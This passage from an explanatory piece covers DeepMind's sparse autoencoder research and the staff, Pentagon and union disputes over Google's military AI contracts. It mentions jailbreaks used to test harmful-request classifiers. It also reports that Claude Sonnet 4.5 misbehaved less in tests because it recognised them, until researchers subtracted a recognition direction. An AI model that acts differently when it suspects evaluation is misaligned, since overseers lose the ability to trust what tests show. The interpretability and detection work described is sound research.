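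The DeepMind team had reached a similar result on a safety task. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on classifiers they had trained to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get round a model's safeguards. They tested the classifiers on different jailbreaks from those used in training. They had expected a classifier built from a few meaningful latents to ignore accidental patterns in the training data, and so to work better on the new jailbreaks.

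Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect even on the new jailbreaks, scoring 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A single latent could not fit even the training examples. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the latents that best separated harmless from harmful prompts did so by activating on question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such cues before the final test, which probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also find this kind of flaw.

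Smith and colleagues announced that the team would give SAE research a lower priority. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring odd behaviour in models, but no longer expected them to transform the field. They suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the team had chosen a poor test, because even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce classifiers that work better on new cases. In Marks's view, the failure was weak evidence about whether SAEs find concepts. Marks also complained that the field had been bad at choosing tasks on which interpretability had a realistic chance of beating other methods.

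Marks preferred tasks where the data can't separate a false cue from the real one. For example, a program that guesses occupations from short biographies may rely partly on gender. Even without labelled examples of gender, you can read through the latents the program uses and switch off the ones related to gender. Marks had done this in earlier work, but conceded that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Another commenter doubted that the problem would come up much in practice, since a developer could put the same effort into collecting better data.

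Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told Marks that the decision rested on more than this experiment. SAEs had failed on several other tasks, had many known flaws, and had succeeded mostly in niche settings. Nanda agreed that the tasks could have been better and asked for suggestions. But detecting harmful requests has practical use, and he thought the size of the gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

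Marks is right that a perfect SAE could have failed the main test, but a second result in the same study is harder to explain away. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations, its score on the new jailbreaks fell by 0.048. A perfect SAE would have caused no drop, so these SAEs were discarding information that the task needed.

### The new direction and Gemma Scope 2

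By December 2025 the team no longer made completely reverse-engineering neural networks its main aim. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes that researchers pick a concrete safety problem, try the simplest method first, and measure whether it works. The team wrote that in 2024 it had judged its SAEs by how accurate they were for a given number of active latents, and had learned little from this about what the SAEs were useful for.

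Its main example came from Anthropic, which found before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model's rate of misbehaviour in tests had dropped to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising them. When researchers there subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had computed the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

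The team nevertheless released a successor to its tools. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), dated 19 December, covers every size of the Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over 1 trillion parameters for the release. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirmed that basic research on SAEs was still a low priority, but the team hoped others would find the tools useful.

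*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes several improvements. The new set includes transcoders, which approximate how an MLP transforms its input, whereas an SAE only reconstructs the activations at one point. This makes it easier to trace how latents in one layer produce latents in a later one. For the chat models, the team trained the SAEs further on real responses. The team also changed the sparsity penalty, which in 2024 depended only on the average number of active latents. A latent could therefore be active on a large share of text, and mean very little, as long as others were rarely active. The new version also penalizes latents that are active too often.

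Researchers were still using SAEs in 2026, largely for exploration. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 to identify the latents in a Gemma 3 model that were most active on each of four classes of text, but draws no statistical conclusions from them. Anthropic was still developing the method, and its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) includes work on SAEs that average over a whole turn of a conversation.

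### Do the latents match real concepts?

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so nobody can check an SAE's latents against one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore trained four types of SAE on artificial activations. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of 3,200 known directions.

In the more realistic version of the test, some directions were much more common than others. The SAEs reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations, but JumpReLU and two other types recovered only 7% to 9% of the known directions, almost all of them among the most common. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each activation, did best, recovering 43%. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered nearly every one and the other three types recovered almost none.

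Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations from Gemma 2 2B and handicapped some of the SAEs. They fixed the encoder or the latents' directions at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. The handicapped SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones:

| Test on Gemma 2 2B | Handicapped SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions of the latents predict their activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
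| Detecting a given concept from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found real concepts. The last handicap is less restrictive than it sounds, though, because a direction that keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start can still have a learned component up to 0.6 times its total length. Korznikov and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on 500 million tokens, while Google used 4 to 16 billion for each of Gemma Scope's, so the study is better evidence about the tests than about Gemma Scope.

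The amount of training data does affect which latents an SAE learns. In October 2026, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data from Gemma 2 2B and tried to match their latents with those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the 500-million-token SAE on several standard tests, but only 2% of its latents had a close match. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. An SAE can thus do well on the tests even though most of its latents would not reappear in one trained on more data, so it is worth checking that a particular latent reappears before basing a claim on it.

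### A return to neurons

In the autumn of 2026 several researchers questioned the premise that individual neurons can't be interpreted, which had made SAEs seem necessary. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), of the interpretability company Goodfire, found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in a language model's MLPs have short, accurate descriptions and behave predictably.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic on 23 November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed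 two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata, who also works at Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. Results from an image model can't establish whether the same is true of language models.

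If neurons are as readable as these studies suggest, researchers can study a model without training a second network to interpret it. They would still have to work out how neurons combine. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a single fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to that fact.

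## August: the staff letter on military contracts

On 22 August 2024, TIME revealed a staff letter dated 16 May. Nearly 200 people, about 5% of Google DeepMind's staff, had signed it. TIME had seen a copy and spoken to five people with knowledge of the matter, so its report is good evidence of what the signatories wanted. It is weaker evidence of what the other 95% thought, since some of them may have agreed but preferred not to sign.

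The signatories named no military and stressed that the letter was not about the politics of any particular conflict, but the articles they linked to concerned Israel. One was a TIME report from April that Google had a direct contract to supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli military. In others, journalists reported allegations that the military used AI for mass surveillance and to choose bombing targets in Gaza, and that Israel required its weapons firms to buy cloud services from Google and Amazon.

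The letter contained three requests to DeepMind's leaders:

- Investigate whether militaries and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud.
- End military users' access to DeepMind technology.
- Set up a new body responsible for preventing military use in future.

Four people told TIME that by August Google had done none of this. One said that staff had received "no meaningful response from leadership".

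### The promises and what they covered

The signatories wrote that they believed DeepMind's leaders shared their concerns, and they had some reason to believe it. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders made it a condition that nobody would use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. Alex Turner, a research scientist at the company until June 2026, gives Hassabis's wording as "military or intelligence purposes" in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. DeepMind's leaders also hoped that an independent ethics board would govern how Google used the technology. The board met once before Google replaced it with a company-wide policy, the AI Principles.

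Google published the Principles in 2018 after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to bring AI into drone operations. Thousands of employees signed a petition, several resigned, and Google abandoned the contract, as Nolan wrote in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). Also in 2018, DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean signed a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision.

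These commitments differed a good deal in scope:

| Commitment | What it ruled out | Could Google still sell general AI services to a military? |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of the 2014 sale, as Hassabis described it | Any military or intelligence use of DeepMind technology | No |
| Pledge of 2018 | Taking part in, or supporting, the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons | Yes, unless the services supported such weapons |
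| AI Principles of 2018 | Weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates international norms, and technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Yes |
| AI Principles since February 2025 | No specific ban on weapons or surveillance | Yes |

The signatories overstated what Google had promised when they argued that any involvement with militaries and weapons makers went against the AI Principles. The Principles did not stop Google from having military customers, and a general cloud service is not a weapon. Google had also promised not to build AI likely to cause overall harm, but it could make an exception if it concluded that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The 2014 condition supports the signatories' argument much better, but it was part of an agreement between the founders and Google, and the staff were not a party to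 it.

### How the models reached military customers

Militaries could use DeepMind's models without signing a contract with DeepMind. After the laboratory's failed bid for autonomy and the 2023 merger, Google included DeepMind's technology in the Cloud software it sold to governments and armed forces, among them Israel's defence ministry. In April 2024 a DeepMind employee told TIME that the laboratory no longer really had a say in such sales.

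The Israeli sales came under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract through which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. A Google spokesperson told TIME that Nimbus was for government ministries using the ordinary commercial cloud, and that the ministries had agreed to Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy. The spokesperson said the work was not "directed at" highly sensitive, classified or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services.

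Google had described Nimbus this way before, and the signatories had responded in May that Google had not denied that its technology enabled violence, or surveillance that violated international norms. One of them told TIME that the statement was "so specifically unspecific" that nobody knew what it meant.

The criticism is fair, because a defence ministry is a government ministry and could be a customer without making the statement false. The statement also doesn't rule out military work unrelated to weapons or intelligence, such as payroll. It describes the contract's purpose, while the signatories wanted to know what customers were doing. But TIME's report contains no evidence that the Israeli military used DeepMind's models to choose targets, and the signatories asked for an investigation because they did not know whether it had.

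Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered the letter at a staff meeting in June. According to notes that TIME reviewed, she said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI applications for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms and use policy legally bound Cloud customers. The first assurance covers only what DeepMind itself builds and deploys, but a customer can use a general-purpose model in ways its developers never planned.

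The second assurance depends on Google noticing when a customer breaks the rules. The policy prohibits using Google's products for violence that can cause death, serious harm or injury. But several Google workers told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company sees little of what government customers do on its infrastructure, so checking might be difficult or impossible. This is less of an obstacle to the signatories' first request, because Google could look up which militaries and weapons makers were paying for its cloud without seeing what they ran on it.

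### The case for selling to democratic governments

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced the change in a post they wrote together. They argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

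Hassabis later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner pointed out the contradiction in an internal channel, where many colleagues said they were disappointed. Hassabis may have been thinking of the company's values, but the written rules had changed, and they no longer included the policy that supported Ibrahim's assurance about weapons and surveillance.

The US Department of Defense made a different argument in early 2026, when it pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. It argued that a supplier should not decide which missions the armed forces may use a product for. Platformer, a technology newsletter, conceded that this sounds reasonable at first, since voters can't hold a private company to account. But it objected that allowing all lawful use would permit almost anything, because the United States has essentially no federal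 law on military AI. No statute covers autonomous weapons, and no regulation sets standards for surveillance that uses AI.

The Pentagon is right that elected governments have a better claim than companies to set limits on military AI. That is a strong argument for passing laws on it. Until such laws exist, a supplier that drops its own restrictions leaves most of the decisions to the military.

### The Pentagon agreement of 2026

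Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms because it wanted to keep the limits in its contract on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which endangered its sales to other businesses, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI signed an agreement and said the agreement protected the same limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

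Inside Google, Turner tried to prevent a similar agreement. Turner's longer account, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), describes a campaign that began in January over Google's cloud sales to US immigration enforcement agencies. Senior managers insisted that Google would not sign with the Pentagon. Turner wrote a 25-page counter-proposal, with contract language and ways to oversee how the military used the models, and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. More junior employees did a first review, but Turner never heard back from the senior staff.

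Turner doubted that petitions or even mass resignations would change Google's position, but thought a few hard-to-replace people might. About 250 employees of Google DeepMind and Google Research signed an internal petition to Dean, then the company's chief scientist. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which Turner had asked for. Turner also wanted Dean to threaten to resign if Google accepted the Pentagon's terms, and believes, without direct evidence, that Dean never made that threat.

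In late April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees had urged the company not to sign, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Six other AI companies also reached agreements with the Pentagon. Turner learned of Google's agreement from a group chat at 11:45 at night and says the company never announced it internally.

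Turner wrote that the contract reportedly had even fewer restrictions than OpenAI's and that Google had signed away its ability to restrict how the military used its models. Turner had fought the deal and resigned over it, but "any lawful purpose" is hard to reconcile with the condition Hassabis obtained in 2014, which ruled out all military purposes.

The episode also tested Hassabis's way of keeping AI safe inside a large company. He told his biographer that he had first wanted safeguards that did not depend on trust, but later focused on building "real trust" and having a seat at the table when decisions were made. Turner replies that Hassabis had that seat for every one of these contracts, and that employees with ethical concerns won no binding terms in the last one. Turner allows that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether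 it did, which is a weakness of any safeguard that relies on one executive's influence.

Turner left on 9 June. When Dean left Google in August, Turner wrote that the departure honoured the 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connected it with the Pentagon.

### The union drive in London

The signatories had asked their leaders to act in 2024, and by May 2026 some of the London staff were seeking a formal right to negotiate. Members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at Google DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would oblige management to bargain with the union. They asked the company in a letter to recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite, as representatives of at least 1,000 people. Nolan reported that this would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory.

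The 98% figure covers only people who had already joined the CWU, so it may not represent staff as a whole. Google correctly replied that its staff had not voted on whether to unionise.

The unions wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, and to restore the commitment on weapons and surveillance that it had dropped in 2025. They also asked for an independent ethics body, much like the third request in the 2024 letter, and for employees to have the right to refuse work on a project on moral grounds, which the letter had not mentioned. The CWU said the campaign would include "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

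Management declined to recognise the unions voluntarily in a letter of 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). This opened a negotiation period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, according to Reuters, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to order recognition.

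In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids, resigned over Google's contracts with the Pentagon and Israel. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that she had stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. Liguori also published her employment contract, which banned her from ever disparaging the company. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reported that Google DeepMind was looking to change this clause, including for people who had already signed it.

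Employees disagree about how much power they have. Some told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened their position since Project Maven. Those who spoke to Steinhorn, whose newsletter is sympathetic to the union, thought Google couldn't ignore the London researchers because they were too hard to replace. So far the evidence better supports the first group, because Google gave up Maven after the 2018 protests but signed the 2026 agreement despite new protests.

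On 1 December 2026 the London office's 1,200 employees had not yet voted on the union. A simple majority of those voting would be enough to win, though organisers hoped that more than half the office would take part. Employees told Steinhorn that the company's position is that a union could negotiate only over holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts or technologies people work on. Google had already described the unions' request in May as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". If the company's position holds, the staff could win their vote and still have no right to bargain over military contracts.
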